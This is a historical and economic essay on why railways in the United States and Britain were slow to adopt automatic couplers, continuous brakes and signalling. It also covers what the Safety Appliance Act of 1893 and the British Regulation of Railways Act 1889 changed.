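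Usselman (1984) argues in *Air Brakes for Freight Trains* that this exchange of cars created obstacles that did not exist for passenger trains. In 1889, 92 per cent of American passenger cars had automatic air brakes, compared with less than 8 per cent of freight cars. Several western railways, including the Union Pacific and the Santa Fe, began fitting freight brakes early, which fits this explanation because they exchanged fewer cars with other lines. They also had mountains to cross, which made good brakes more valuable, and shared ownership made it easier for some of them to act together. By 1891 the Northern Pacific had air brakes on 75 to 80 per cent of its freight cars, according to a research note published by Stanford University.

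### The industry chooses its equipment

The obvious solution was for the companies to agree on one coupler and one brake. The managers who designed, bought and repaired the companies' cars had formed the Master Car Builders' Association in 1867. But according to Invention & Technology's *The Strongest Handshake In The World*, its members raised the question of couplers and put it off year after year until 1885.

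Railways could cooperate when they wanted to. From about the middle of the century, several federal judges made companies that infringed a patent pay three times what the invention had saved them. The leading railways formed associations to share the cost of fighting these cases, and in the late 1870s they lobbied Congress to change the law, as Usselman (1999) recounts in *Patents, Engineering Professionals, and the Pipelines of Innovation*. The patent claims threatened them with large payments, much larger than what they usually paid when a brakeman lost his fingers.

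In September 1885 the Master Car Builders tested 42 couplers over three days in a freight yard at Buffalo. Each had to work on straight track and sharp curves and connect to the old link-and-pin couplers. Some broke, and one gripped so well that the testers needed a bar to separate the cars. In 1887 the association settled on the type invented by Eli Janney, a dry goods clerk in Virginia, which works like two hands hooking their curled fingers together.

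The association had a rule against endorsing patented equipment. In 1888 the owners of Janney's patent gave up their rights to the shape of the gripping surfaces, so other manufacturers could make couplers that would join with his.

Choosing a brake was technically harder. A committee under Godfrey Rhodes, an official of the Chicago, Burlington and Quincy Railroad, held trials on that company's line at Burlington, Iowa, in 1886. Air brakes could stop a train of fifty freight cars, but emergency stops caused violent shocks because the front brakes took hold while the rear cars, where the air pressure had not yet fallen, were still pushing forward. Some people riding in the test cars were thrown forward even though they had packed pillows around themselves.

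The committee recommended none of the brakes and invited the makers to return in 1887. By that autumn Westinghouse had enlarged the pipe and altered the valve on each car. When the driver made an emergency stop, a pressure wave now reached the last car almost at once, and each valve let air straight from the pipe into the brake. This design became standard on freight trains.

Before 1887, companies had a good technical reason not to put air brakes on long freight trains. Railway officials told the Senate that they also had to replace link-and-pin couplers first, because the slack these left in a long train made air brakes impractical. Even after companies agreed on the equipment, most did not buy it. The coupler standard was only a recommendation, and by 1890 less than 14 per cent of freight cars had couplers that met it.

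### Coffin's campaign

While riding in a freight train, Lorenzo Coffin, an Iowa farmer and part-time preacher, saw a brakeman's hand crushed. He began writing to railway officials and newspapers, spoke in churches, and addressed the Master Car Builders. In 1883 he became one of Iowa's railway commissioners and helped get a state safety law passed, but he wanted a national one.

State laws did not solve the problem. Massachusetts approved five automatic couplers, none of which would join with any of the others. Michigan approved seven, which were also incompatible with one another. McDonald says that the conflicting requirements led some people in the industry to support a federal law, although the companies had generally opposed regulation because of its cost and the disruption they expected. Lobbyists told Congress that Coffin's proposals would cost $25 million to $30 million and bankrupt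 the railways.

Invention & Technology calls the unions surprisingly passive, while McDonald says they strongly supported safety laws. They had at least become active by 1890, when E. F. O'Shea of the 15,000-member Brotherhood of Railroad Brakemen described his members' choice: "To quit is starvation, and to continue is death".

The campaign also gained official support. State railway commissioners unanimously asked the Interstate Commerce Commission to look into federal rules for brakes and couplers, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *President Benjamin Harrison (1889-1893)*. In December 1889 President Harrison asked Congress for a law, comparing the danger these workers faced to that of soldiers in wartime. Congress passed no law, and he asked again in 1890 and 1891. Both main parties promised legislation in their 1892 platforms. The House agreed to the Senate's version by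 181 votes to 85, and Harrison signed it on 2 March 1893, two days before he left office.

### The terms of the Act

The British Act of 1889 had allowed the Board of Trade to issue orders. U.S. Congress' *An act to promote the safety of employees and travelers upon railroads* instead put duties directly on every railway engaged in interstate commerce:

- From 1 July 1895, every car needed secure handholds on its ends and sides, and couplers at a standard height.
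- From 1 January 1898, every car needed automatic couplers that workers could also release without going between the cars.
- From the same date, every engine needed power brakes, and every train needed enough cars with power brakes for the driver to control its speed without using brakemen.

The penalty was $100 for each violation. The Interstate Commerce Commission had to report any violations it learned of to federal prosecutors, but it could give a railway more time for "good cause".

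Two other provisions changed the companies' incentives. Once a railway had equipped enough of its own cars with power brakes, it could refuse cars from other lines that lacked compatible brakes, so a company that delayed risked having its cars turned away. Under the Act, employers also could no longer defend themselves by arguing that a worker injured by illegal equipment had accepted the risk merely by staying in the job after learning of the equipment.

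Congress relied heavily on choices that the industry had already made or could make quickly. It gave the American Railway Association, which represented the companies, ninety days to choose the standard height for couplers, and told the Commission to set it if the association failed. The Commission adopted the association's figure that June.

The Act did not name Janney's coupler or Westinghouse's brake, or even require one company's automatic couplers to join with another's. Without the Master Car Builders' standard, Congress might therefore have repeated Massachusetts's mistake on a national scale.

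### Did the law force companies to act?

The order of events suggests that Congress mostly ratified what the industry had already decided. The standard coupler and the improved freight brake both came at least five years before the Act, and some companies had already started buying this equipment. According to ExplorePAHistory, a newspaper reported in November 1887 that the Bee Line, a railway running into Cleveland, had built 25 freight cars with air brakes. Usselman finds that most railways equipped their freight trains only after they had developed ways to make such decisions jointly, so much of the credit goes to the industry's own organisations.

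The economic historian Albert Fishlow went further and suggested that the earlier delay was rational, because air brakes raised productivity much less than improvements such as steel rails. Usselman replies that this may be right in hindsight, but that managers at the time did not know how the brakes would affect their costs. In their letters, they argued about whether faster freight trains would be worth anything. Fishlow's calculation also concerns what railways gained, so it does not settle whether the delay was reasonable for the brakemen.

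The slow pace of adoption suggests that the law played a larger role. Three years after the Master Car Builders chose a coupler, less than 14 per cent of cars had one that met the standard. In the hypothetical example of the ten railways, conversion continues without outside pressure only after half the cars have the new coupler. The real threshold is unknown, but in 1890 most companies were clearly still waiting to convert.

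By the middle of 1898, 68 per cent of cars had automatic couplers. Companies would have fitted some of these without a law, as they replaced old cars. But the original deadline had already passed, and companies had been asking for more time, many saying that the depression of the 1890s had prevented them from buying air brakes. The Commission extended the deadline to January 1900 and then to August. The requests show that the law required many companies to move faster than they would have chosen to.

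The industry chose the equipment, and the law set a date by which each company's competitors would also have to buy it. The law mattered even to managers who already favoured automatic couplers, because they no longer had to worry about coupling to other companies' old equipment for decades.

### The clause Britain dropped

British workers had wanted similar protection. Hansard records that the Trades Union Congress and the railway workers' annual congress had repeatedly called for the Board of Trade to have more power over safety. Hicks Beach's first bill of 1889 included a clause on goods wagon couplings, but he dropped it to save the rest of the bill.

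Charles M'Laren, MP for the railway town of Crewe, said only the clause had made the bill valuable to railway workers. According to Hansard, he blamed its removal on "a few interested persons", meaning the owners of private wagons more than the railway companies. Collieries and merchants, which owned many of the wagons on British lines, would have had to pay for new couplings, but the men killed between the buffers were usually not their employees.

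That made the coordination problem harder than in the United States, where the railways owned most of the freight cars and employed the brakemen. But Parliament could still have done what the American Act did and forbidden railways to haul unequipped cars, whoever owned them.

M'Laren and Channing both thought better drafting might have saved the clause. Channing's own earlier bill had only required couplings to meet a standard of safety, and M'Laren believed a more moderate clause would meet little resistance even then. Hicks Beach would not risk introducing one so late in the session.

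Timing probably mattered more than the drafting. Armagh had created an urgent demand for better passenger brakes, and Hicks Beach could get them required that summer by giving up the coupling clause. American campaigners did not face this choice, because passenger trains there already had air brakes and the bill was mainly about freight. They could also keep trying for years, and Harrison had to ask Congress three times.

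Britain also had less to gain from freight brakes. Its goods trains were generally shorter, and their crews relied on the brakes of the engine and the guard's van rather than sending men along the roofs. This does not explain why Britain failed to act on couplings, since British workers were also dying between wagons.

### Why passengers came first

In the year to June 1891, American railways killed 2,660 of their employees and 293 passengers. Yet companies had fitted better brakes and couplers to passenger trains many years earlier. In 1874 the Pittsburgh, Fort Wayne and Chicago Railway tested Janney's coupler, liked it, and fitted it to 152 passenger cars over the next four years, but left the old couplers on its 5,000 freight cars. Its parent company, the Pennsylvania Railroad, adopted the coupler in 1876, also for passenger cars only.

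The exchange of cars between companies explains part of this. Passenger cars mostly stayed on their own company's line, so the company got the full benefit of any improvement. There were also only about 26,000 passenger cars in 1889, compared with just over a million freight cars.

The companies also had more to lose when passengers were hurt than when workers were. Passengers could sue or travel by another line, and newspapers widely reported a collision that killed twenty of them. Coupling usually injured one man at a time, in a yard out of public view. Courts often held that he had accepted the danger by taking the job, and the company could replace him.

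Even the demand for reform came later for freight crews than for passengers. According to Usselman, Charles Clark, a historian of the American railway safety movement, argued that concern about freight trains grew out of the invention of the air brake. Concern about passenger trains had existed before there was a good remedy.

Handholds help separate these explanations. A handhold is an iron bar bolted to the end of a car, far simpler than an air brake, and it gives a brakeman something to grip whatever coupler the next car has. A company could therefore fit handholds without waiting for other companies. Yet McDonald reports that they were the exception on American cars of the period, and it took the 1893 Act to make them compulsory. Coordination was a real obstacle to automatic couplers and freight brakes, but it cannot explain why companies left off handholds. The more likely reason is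 that injuries to workers cost companies too little.

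## Was lack of money the reason safety spending lagged?

Railway directors often said that they could not afford better signals and brakes, and for the poorest companies this was probably true. But several of the companies that lagged furthest behind had money and spent it on other things, and at least one poor company paid for interlocking once the Board of Trade could withhold something the company wanted. The best statistics come from American railways in the twentieth century. They show a link between financial losses and accidents, but mainly because struggling companies let their track decay, which is a different problem from being slow to buy new inventions.

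### What a failing company has to lose

A company short of money may neglect safety because it cannot raise the cash, but also because it has too little to lose. Suppose an accident would cost £1,000, and a precaution costing £20 a year would cut the yearly chance of one from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. A company that would have to pay the full £1,000 expects to lose an average of £50 a year without the precaution and £10 with it. The precaution saves its owners £40 a year for £20, so they should buy it.

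Now suppose the company is worth only £200. If the accident happens, the company goes bankrupt and its owners lose £200, while its lenders and the injured passengers bear the other £800. The owners' expected loss is £10 a year without the precaution and £2 with it, so spending £20 would save them only £8.

| What the company is worth | Owners' expected yearly loss without the precaution | Owners' expected yearly loss with it | Value of the precaution to the owners |
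|---|---|---|---|
| £1,000 or more | £50 | £10 | £40 |
| £500 | £25 | £5 | £20 |
| £200 | £10 | £2 | £8 |

If the company is worth less than £500, its owners do better without the precaution, even though the precaution would save twice its cost when everyone's losses are counted.

The temptation is even greater because a railway pays for prevention now and for accidents later. Savage explains in *The Economics of Railroad Safety* (1998) that the owners of a nearly bankrupt railway can cut precautions and take the savings as profit, perhaps for years, before a serious accident happens. If one does, they can declare the company bankrupt.

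Some owners of failing companies will still be careful. Rose (1987), in *Financial Influences on Airline Safety*, points out that bankruptcy can itself be expensive, so managers have a reason to avoid anything that makes it more likely. Failing airlines also tended to merge with other carriers instead of closing, and a bad accident record would reduce what a buyer would pay. Failing railways often found buyers too, but Savage doubts that this restrained them much, because several American railways still let their track deteriorate in the 1960s.

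A separate problem is that a company that wants to be safe may be unable to raise the cash. Golbe and Filer's *Debt, Profitability, and Investment in Workplace Safety* describes the theory that managers know more than lenders about whether a project is worthwhile, so lenders charge extra for the risk of being misled, and a company finds it cheaper to use its own earnings. The problem may be worse for safety spending, since a lender can hardly judge how many accidents a new brake will prevent. A company with low profits might therefore put off a precaution it would have bought in a better year. The borrowing clause in the British Act of 1889 dealt with this problem.

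Heavy debt does not always make a company careless. Golbe and Filer studied 5,492 safety inspections at 793 American plants in thirteen industries between 1972 and 1987. Companies with higher operating margins had better safety records, as the theory predicts, but so in general did companies with more debt. Two possible reasons are that lenders monitor managers and that managers with large interest payments fear anything that might cause a default. The companies in the study were large and publicly traded, so probably few were as close to failure as an American railway in 1893. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that a railway neglected safety just because it had borrowed heavily.

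### Why a solvent company might also hold back

A company can escape the cost of an accident without going bankrupt. Suppose £600 of the £1,000 loss falls on workers who have no claim against the company that could pay in full. That company then loses only £400, so the precaution is worth £16 a year to its owners, and they will not spend £20 on it.

Accidents differ greatly in how much of the damage falls on the railway. Savage estimates that collisions and derailments cost Americans about $415 million a year in the mid-1990s. Damage to the railways' own property made up 42 per cent of that cost, harm to customers and their goods 26 per cent, harm to employees 22 per cent and harm to bystanders 8 per cent. A railway would therefore lose a good deal from a collision even if nobody could sue it. When a man was crushed between two wagons, however, the wagons were usually undamaged and the line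 stayed open.

Channing gave the Commons an example of the result in 1886, according to Hansard. Companies were prepared to spend £3 10s, presumably on each carriage, on electric communication to reassure first-class passengers about a murderer who might appear once in twenty years. A satisfactory safety coupling reportedly cost £1 a wagon, and a shunter might risk his life coupling that wagon every week. Railway workers had raised £500 as prize money for the best design. Channing's comparison is a little unfair, because companies had many more wagons than carriages, so fitting them all would have cost a lot. But a company that was simply short of money would have looked for the cheapest way to save a life, and by that measure it should have bought safety couplings before electric communication.

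Passengers could push a company to be safer by travelling with a rival, but only if they could tell which line was safer. In Savage's account, if passengers know roughly how safe railways are in general but cannot tell one company from another, a company that cuts its precautions saves money and loses no customers. Its rivals then do the same, until all of them offer the bare minimum. Victorian passengers could judge the comfort of the seats but not whether the brake would hold if the train divided. The Board's published returns and accident reports gave newspapers some way to compare companies, which is one reason false returns mattered.

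Waiting can also save a railway money when other companies are experimenting. A company that bought continuous brakes early might choose a type that it later had to scrap, and others could learn from its mistake. Going first with freight couplers brought hardly any benefit, because each needed a matching coupler on the next car.

Some of these incentives favour safety. Rose adds that insurers raise premiums for companies that take more risks, and that employees may resist unsafe work or demand higher pay for it. Pilots and flight attendants, for example, have obvious reasons to care about an airline's maintenance. Rose also says that how much pressure employees can apply depends on what other jobs they could get. A brakeman in 1890 usually had little choice of other work.

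### How far compensation deterred accidents

The companies' defenders argued mainly that legal claims already gave directors every reason to prevent accidents. Channing answered that compensation for personal injuries came to less than 1 per cent of working expenditure. He put compensation at between a sixth of a penny and a halfpenny per train mile, out of running costs of about 30 to 36 pence, so the share could have been anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.7 per cent.

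Even at the top of that range, a precaution that halved a company's claims would have reduced its working costs by less than 1 per cent. Some precautions cost much more than such a saving could justify. Sir Joseph Pease said in the same debate that the block system cost the Great Northern, an English company, about £120,000 a year to work. The accident that Bolton described was unusually expensive, and it cost the Caledonian £55,000. The Great Northern would have had to avoid more than two accidents like it every year to pay for its signalling from savings on compensation alone. Pease thought the system had been worthwhile, but the first benefit he mentioned was that it made traffic easier to handle.

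Claims gave companies a better reason to take cheap precautions. For about fifteen years the Caledonian had paid an average of £10,000 a year in rewards to staff who went twelve months without contributing to an accident. Preventing one disaster like Bolton's would have paid for more than five years of them. The rewards also suited the companies' usual view that accidents were the fault of careless men.

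Large companies could not expect to escape such claims through bankruptcy. Bolton said that his £55,000 equalled about 1 per cent of dividend. If he meant one percentage point on the ordinary shares, their nominal value was around £5.5 million, and the Caledonian could have paid for many such accidents before its shareholders lost everything. The first line of the table therefore describes a company like this much better than the last line does. If such a company spent too little on safety, it was more likely because it lost less from accidents than the victims did, or because its managers underestimated the risk.

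### Rich and poor companies in Britain and Ireland

The Newry and Armagh Railway was very poor. According to Campbell's *The Newry and Armagh Railway and Lissummon Tunnel*, the company spent £135,000 on its first three and a half miles, about twice the usual cost per mile, and its chairman took some of the money for himself. It opened this section in 1854 with two second-hand locomotives and three carriages. In the second half of 1856 its net revenue was £3. The company decided its only hope was to extend the line to Armagh. The extension took until 1864, and less than two years later a receiver was in charge. In 1878 the company could not pay for a locomotive it had ordered.

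A company in this state could not have bought block signals or new brakes from its earnings, and lenders would have been foolish to pay for them. It also had little left to lose. The Great Northern of Ireland took it over in 1879 for £60,000 in cash and £165,000 in shares, a little over half of the nearly £400,000 the line had cost. An accident as expensive as the Caledonian's would have cost a quarter of the sale price.

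But the Armagh disaster happened ten years after the sale, to a train that the Great Northern was running with its own engine, staff and brakes. The Newry company's poverty may explain why the line had no block system in 1879, but not why it still had none in 1889. The Great Northern paid £60,000 in cash for a bankrupt railway in 1879, a year after Hutchinson had warned it about its brakes, yet it was still using the same kind ten years later. Colonel Makins had estimated that automatic brakes for all his own company's vehicles would cost £75,000 to £80,000, a comparable sum. Buying the Newry line removed a competitor and brought in traffic, which better brakes would not have done.

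Lack of money is an even weaker excuse for the London and North Western. It was already buying continuous brakes, though of the wrong kind. Its director Plunket told the Commons in 1886 that it had laid four tracks with special regard to safety, and might not have done so for the shareholders' benefit alone. He was defending his company, and extra tracks also carry extra trains. Still, a railway that could pay for four tracks could surely have paid for automatic brakes. The first obstacles were its chairman's distrust of them and its superintendent's stake in another design. The cost of scrapping the brakes it had already fitted became an obstacle only later.

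A general shortage of funds cannot easily explain the Brighton company's record in 1861 either. The company led in interlocking but lagged in block signals, although the same shareholders had to fund both. A likelier reason for the lag is its managers' worry that signalmen would become less alert.

The poorer of the two neighbouring railways that Mundella described in 1886 is the best case for blaming poverty. He said it had no interlocking because it paid no dividend. But it raised the money once Chamberlain made interlocking a condition of further powers, perhaps because it then had a project that investors might support. Before that, its directors had evidently preferred to risk more accidents.

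The poorest lines also tended to have the least traffic, which makes their behaviour harder to judge. The Newry and Armagh ran about four trains a day each way between Goraghwood and Armagh. The block system would not have raised its earnings, and with so few trains there was less chance of a collision. Robertson, who had raised capital for railways in Wales, told the Commons that slow trains in poor districts did not need the same precautions as expresses. He and Bolton both suggested a second class of railway with lighter requirements. Robertson also said that it was always hard to find investors for these lines, though landowners, and then local tradesmen, might eventually take shares.

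Robertson had a point, since a rule that made a small railway too expensive to build might leave people travelling by road, which had its own risks. But running few trains did not protect the passengers at Armagh, where the two trains that collided had been due to leave twenty minutes apart.

Lack of money probably delayed signalling on many of the poor lines that still had no block system in 1885. It does not explain the London and North Western's brakes or the Great Northern of Ireland's ten years of inaction. British companies in general could probably have raised the money, since the leading ones borrowed almost as cheaply as the state.

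### Losses and accidents in the 1960s

Nineteenth century records offer only a few cases like these, and the effect of a company's wealth is hard to separate from the effects of its traffic, managers and geography. Economists have compared many more twentieth century companies, but those companies operated under very different conditions. By the 1960s American railways had block signals, air brakes and automatic couplers. They were losing traffic to lorries, and the Interstate Commerce Commission controlled their rates.

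The study closest to this question was published in 1983 by the economist Devra Golbe. According to Savage, she compared collisions and derailments with net income at ninety of the larger American railways between 1963 and 1967, measuring both per ton of train moved one mile. The loss-making railways had accident rates two thirds higher than the profitable ones. Among the loss-makers, larger losses were strongly related to higher accident rates.

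Savage reports no such pattern within the profitable group. The study therefore supports the idea that losses are dangerous, but it does not establish that a railway earning 3 per cent was less safe than one earning 6. This limits its relevance to late Victorian Britain, where most large companies earned disappointing returns but seldom made a loss.

Other differences between the companies could explain part of the gap. Many of the weakest railways were in the East and Midwest, and they may have done more switching (sorting cars in yards), which causes many collisions and derailments. Accidents also cost money, so some railways might have lost money because they had accidents, although this effect was probably small. Savage's $415 million for the mid-1990s was less than 2 per cent of the nearly $27 billion that the large railways spent in 1996 on running trains, administration and maintenance.

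There is also good evidence of how losses led to accidents. Railways in the 1960s saved money by putting off work on their track. Rails and sleepers wear out slowly, so a company could do this for several years before trains began to derail more often. Customers could not easily see it, and Savage calls it a "particularly insidious form of cheating". Derailments and injuries to employees eventually rose, and Congress gave the federal government authority over all areas of railway safety in 1970. In the 1987 article *Railroad Deregulation*, Barnekov says that accidents caused by poorly maintained track were still increasing at an alarming rate by the late 1970s.

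Hadley had already warned investors in 1885 about companies whose spending on repairs shrank year after year. But letting old equipment decay is different from declining to buy new equipment. A failing railway can save on track by doing nothing, while a profitable one has good reason to keep its track sound because bad track delays trains and wrecks cars. Companies had to decide to buy new brakes and signals, and profitable ones often decided against it. Golbe's result is therefore better evidence of how bankrupt American railways maintained their lines in the 1890s than of why the London and North Western chose the wrong brake.

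Low investment in track could still cause derailments after a railway had sold the line. After 1980 large American railways sold many branch lines to small new ones. Between 1994 and 1996 the smallest class of railway had 8.8 derailments per million train-miles, compared with 2.4 for the largest. Savage attributes this partly to how much switching small railways did, and partly to poor track after years of low investment by the previous owners. Most of these derailments killed no one because the trains were moving slowly.

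Solvent companies also cut corners. The Union Pacific, for example, grew by 80 per cent through acquisitions in the mid-1990s. It then cut dispatchers and supervisors, among other things, to recover some of the cost and impress its shareholders. Delays and accidents soon increased, and customers and the government demanded that it fix the problems. Customers noticed much faster than they would have noticed rotting sleepers, because their goods were late.

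Earlier studies of other industries, which Golbe and Filer summarise, are less consistent. Golbe's own study of airlines found little statistical relationship between profits and safety. A study of nuclear power plants found no evidence that financial strength affected safety, while one of road hauliers found a significant link. Another airline study found that profitable companies spent differently on maintenance, but that maintenance spending was not significantly related to accidents.

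The strongest airline result comes from Rose's *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), which covers 35 large American carriers from 1957 to 1986. Lower profits went with higher accident rates, particularly at the smaller carriers. A later study by Peter Madsen complicates this result. According to Dawn's *Less safety conscious firms* (2015), he found that accidents at large American airlines between 1990 and 2007 were more common when companies were close to their profit targets than when they missed or beat them by a wide margin. Madsen suggests that managers near a target may pay less attention to safety without realising it. If he is right, a financially sound company worried about meeting this year's target may be a greater safety concern than one in obvious financial trouble.

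### What happened when American railways recovered

If losses cause accidents, accidents should fall when railways return to profit. The United States came close to a test of this after the Staggers Act of 1980, which let railways set most of their own rates and made it easier for them to drop services that lost money.

Accidents on the major freight railways fell from more than 11,000 in 1978 to 1,867 in 2013, although the distance their trains travelled doubled. Ellig and McLaughlin, in *The Regulatory Determinants of Railroad Safety*, attribute about 89 per cent of the decline in the accident rate to the Staggers Act. They argue that controls on rates had kept the railways too poor to maintain their track and made it hard for them to raise capital. Once the controls were gone, the companies had the money to prevent accidents and the usual commercial reasons to do so.

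Ellig and McLaughlin compared this with the effect of safety regulation. They measured regulation with software that counts words such as "must" and "prohibited" in federal rules. By this measure, railway safety rules quadrupled after 1975, but they had relatively little effect on accidents after 1980. The rules seem to have helped more in the 1970s, when the railways' own incentives were weak.

The 89 per cent figure needs some caution because the Act applied to every major railway at once, which makes its effect hard to separate from anything else that improved gradually after 1980. A count of words also gives the same weight to a rule about paperwork as to one about broken rails, and it does not measure how strictly inspectors enforced either. *Changes in Railroad Track Accident Rates* (2002) lists four proposed explanations for the fall in accidents caused by track: stricter safety regulation,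 more investment, a better "safety culture" and better technology. Mark Aldrich, the historian of railway accidents, credits both kinds of reform in a book on the period. According to the summary in Hagley's *Back on Track American Railroad Accidents and Safety 1965-2015*, federal regulators drew attention to problems such as bad track and tired drivers, and the Staggers Act left the railways with enough money to deal with them.

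Deregulation also made railways safer in ways unrelated to their finances. Companies closed duplicate routes and ran more unit trains, which carry one kind of freight from a single origin to a single destination. These changes reduced switching. Ellig and McLaughlin include them in the effect of the Act, so only part of their 89 per cent can be due to better finances.

By 1980 the railways had also lost most of their passengers. Their share of travel between cities by public carrier fell from 77 per cent in 1929 to 6 per cent in 1977, according to *Railroad Safety Findings*, from a study for the US Congress. Freight customers are mostly large companies that deal with railways every day and can judge how well they are run. Victorian excursionists were less able to judge this, so profitable railways in the 1880s may have been under less pressure to be safe than profitable railways a century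 later.

### Competition without insolvency

Ruinous competition combines rivalry with poor finances. American transport after about 1980 helps show which of the two harms safety, because governments made the sector more competitive without making every company poorer.

Railways faced much stronger competition after the Staggers Act, from one another and from lorries. Barnekov calculates that their inflation-adjusted revenue fell by just over 25 per cent between 1980 and 1985, though they carried about as much freight. But they cut their expenses by slightly more, partly by reducing their workforce by about 40 per cent, so profits rose a little. Over the longer period, accidents fell sharply. In this case at least, companies could face falling prices and still become safer, as long as their costs fell too.

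Airlines had a similar experience after the government deregulated them in 1978. Critics predicted that price competition would force them to cut corners. Rose's 1987 study found that accidents had been falling by 4 or 5 per cent a year since 1955, and that after deregulation the total was about 30 per cent below that trend. Fatal accidents were also below trend, though by too little to rule out chance. Her 1990 study found that less profitable airlines had more accidents. These results suggest that weak finances were more dangerous than competition itself, although competition can weaken a company's finances.

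*Safety in Numbers?*, by Shashoua, Sridhar and Mittal, is less favourable to competition. It treats each American state as a separate freight market and covers accidents from 1975 to 2016. A 1 per cent increase in market concentration, which rises as a few companies take more of the traffic, was associated with about 0.4 per cent fewer accidents. More concentrated markets had more capital investment, which fits the idea that companies with fewer rivals can charge more and spend some of the money on safety. But cars in those markets were also switched between companies less often. Less switching would prevent accidents even if the remaining railways competed as fiercely as before, so the 0.4 per cent figure overstates how much easing competitive pressure would reduce accidents.

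None of this modern competition was quite like the rate wars between Chicago and the Atlantic. In an ordinary competitive market, prices eventually rise to cover a cost that every company has to pay. Railways in a rate war charged little more than the cost of running the next train, and sometimes less. The cost of installing a signal does not depend on how many trains pass it, so a company could not recover it from such rates, even if its rivals were installing the same signals. Rate wars therefore give a stronger reason to expect railways to neglect safety than competition in general does. But this reason would apply only while a war lasted, and the companies had some choice about what to cut first. The Baltimore and Ohio, for example, kept paying dividends through almost all of the rate wars.

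Companies without much competition could be just as slow to spend on safety. The Great Northern of Ireland, formed in 1876 when three Irish railways merged, had a route between Goraghwood and Armagh through Portadown. In 1879 it absorbed the Newry and Armagh, which owned the direct line, and no other railway was left to undercut it between the two places. It kept sending trains out of Armagh on a time interval for another ten years.

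## What did compulsion change, and what did it cost?

The British Act of 1889 mainly forced the slowest companies to adopt equipment that others already had. The American Act of 1893 affected almost every railway, and within ten years the casualty rate among trainmen coupling cars had fallen by about three quarters. The new couplers probably caused most of that fall. The law made companies fit them sooner, though how much sooner is uncertain. Neither law seems to have ruined the industry, but small lines had more reason to complain than large ones.

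### The slowest British companies

Parliament passed the 1889 Act within 79 days of the Armagh disaster, but the Great Northern of Ireland, which had run the train, got almost three years to comply. Hansard records Hicks Beach telling Channing in August 1890 that the company had promised to fit suitable brakes, and that the Board of Trade would soon order it to do so. The order gave the company eighteen months from 20 November 1890, until May 1892, to complete its brakes, block working and interlocking.

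Under the UK's *Regulation of Railways Act 1889*, if a company missed its deadline, the Board had to apply to the Railway and Canal Commission, a court for railway disputes, which could order the company to obey. The Board could not fine the company. In June 1891, according to Hansard, an MP asked Hicks Beach to promise to apply at once if the Great Northern missed its deadline.

Compulsion mattered for this company, which had kept its old type of brake for eleven years after Hutchinson's warning. Most English companies had less left to do. They would probably have finished the work on their main lines without an order, but perhaps not on their poorer branches.

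Accident figures are a poor test of the Act's effect in Britain. Injuries to passengers in train accidents had already fallen steeply by 1885, so a further fall after 1889 would not show that the law had caused it.

The Act also made companies report staff in safety posts who worked more than a number of hours set by the Board. Parliament regulated railway working hours in 1893, and by 1898 the government had appointed two inspectors to investigate accidents to staff (Esbester 2006, *No Good Reason for the Government to Interfere*).

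### The Festiniog Railway

The Festiniog was a narrow-gauge railway that carried slate, and some passengers, down from the quarries of north Wales. Festipedia's *Day Log/1889-12-21*, a page on the railway's history, summarises John Hughes's reply to the Board on the company's behalf. A typical uphill train had four to eight goods wagons behind the engine, then the passenger carriages and a van, then 50 to 80 empty slate wagons. Trains ran downhill by gravity. Hughes wrote that trains travelled at 15 to 17 miles an hour and could stop in about their own length. He also wrote that continuous automatic brakes would be very expensive and impracticable.

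The directors asked for an exemption, saying that the company had no money for the work and could raise it only at "a very serious disadvantage", that it ran very few trains, and that it had worked safely for 25 years. In 1886 Robertson had said much the same about poor railways in general. But if a coupling had broken near the front of one of these uphill trains, carriages and slate wagons could have run back down the hill together, as the carriages did at Armagh.

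The Board gave way on some points. According to Festipedia's *Day Log/1890-11-14*, Colonel Rich of the Board's railway department wanted the company to stop running passenger carriages between goods wagons and a long string of slate wagons, and to adopt the block system and better brakes. But he accepted that wagons going into the quarries could not carry brake pipes, because rollers and loose slates would break them. The final order, in December 1890, allowed a year for block working and a further year for interlocking and automatic brakes on passenger trains.

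The estimated cost was £2,000. The Act's borrowing clause was meant for companies in this position. If the Festiniog could find lenders within the clause's 5 per cent limit, it would pay at most £100 a year in interest. That would still have burdened a company with no spare cash, but the order did not close the line, which carried passengers until 1939.

### Light railways

A company planning a new rural line, by contrast, had to satisfy the Board before it earned anything. The Light Railways Act of 1896 offered such companies cheaper terms. Promoters could apply to a body of commissioners for an order, which the Board then had to confirm, instead of paying for a private Act of Parliament. The general safety laws, including the 1889 Act, applied to a light railway only as far as its order specified. In return, the order usually limited the weight of trains and their speed, often to 25 miles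 an hour.

Ten years earlier, Robertson and Bolton had suggested something close to this, a second class of railway with lighter requirements. *Requirements for Passenger* (1928), the official rules for new lines, still provided for exemption from the block telegraph and for a cheaper telephone system on light railways.

The 1896 Act suggests that Parliament thought ordinary standards were keeping companies from building in poor districts. It does not show how many lines the safety rules had prevented, because land costs, legal fees and low traffic also discouraged investors. The Act also allowed public loans and grants.

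### A million vehicles

American railways had to change far more equipment. In June 1893, three months after the Safety Appliance Act became law, about a quarter of their locomotives, carriages and wagons had automatic couplers. The table combines these shares, taken from the International Labour Office's 1920s study *Automatic Couplings and the Safety of Railway Workers*, with casualty rates calculated from McDonald's figures for trainmen.

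| Year to 30 June | Vehicles with automatic couplers | Trainmen killed or injured in coupling, per thousand |
|---|---|---|
| 1893 | 25 per cent | 50 |
| 1894 | 27 per cent | 36 |
| 1896 | 41 per cent | 41 |
| 1898 | 67 per cent | 32 |
| 1900 | 94 per cent | 21 |
| 1902 | 98 per cent | 12 |
| 1906 | 99 per cent | 14 |

(The International Labour Office also prints a rate per thousand couplings, but its numbers of couplings are almost identical to McDonald's numbers of trainmen, so that rate is really per thousand men.)

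The number of vehicles with automatic couplers rose by 35,000 in the year after June 1893 and by 51,000 the year after that. In the year to June 1900, just before the final deadline, it rose by 266,000. If companies had kept to the pace of 1894–95, about 45 per cent of vehicles would have had automatic couplers in 1900, less than half the actual share.

That projection is probably too low. The depression was holding back spending in 1894 and 1895, and each company had more to gain from converting as others did so. Aldrich, in *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*, notes that railways had begun fitting the new brakes and couplers after 1888, partly because the equipment raised productivity. Savage says that companies that signed the industry's car-exchange agreements had to use the Janney coupler from 1887. If so, the rule had little effect, since three quarters of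 vehicles still had no automatic coupler six years later. Without the Act, companies would probably have converted most of their cars eventually, but many would have taken until well after 1900.

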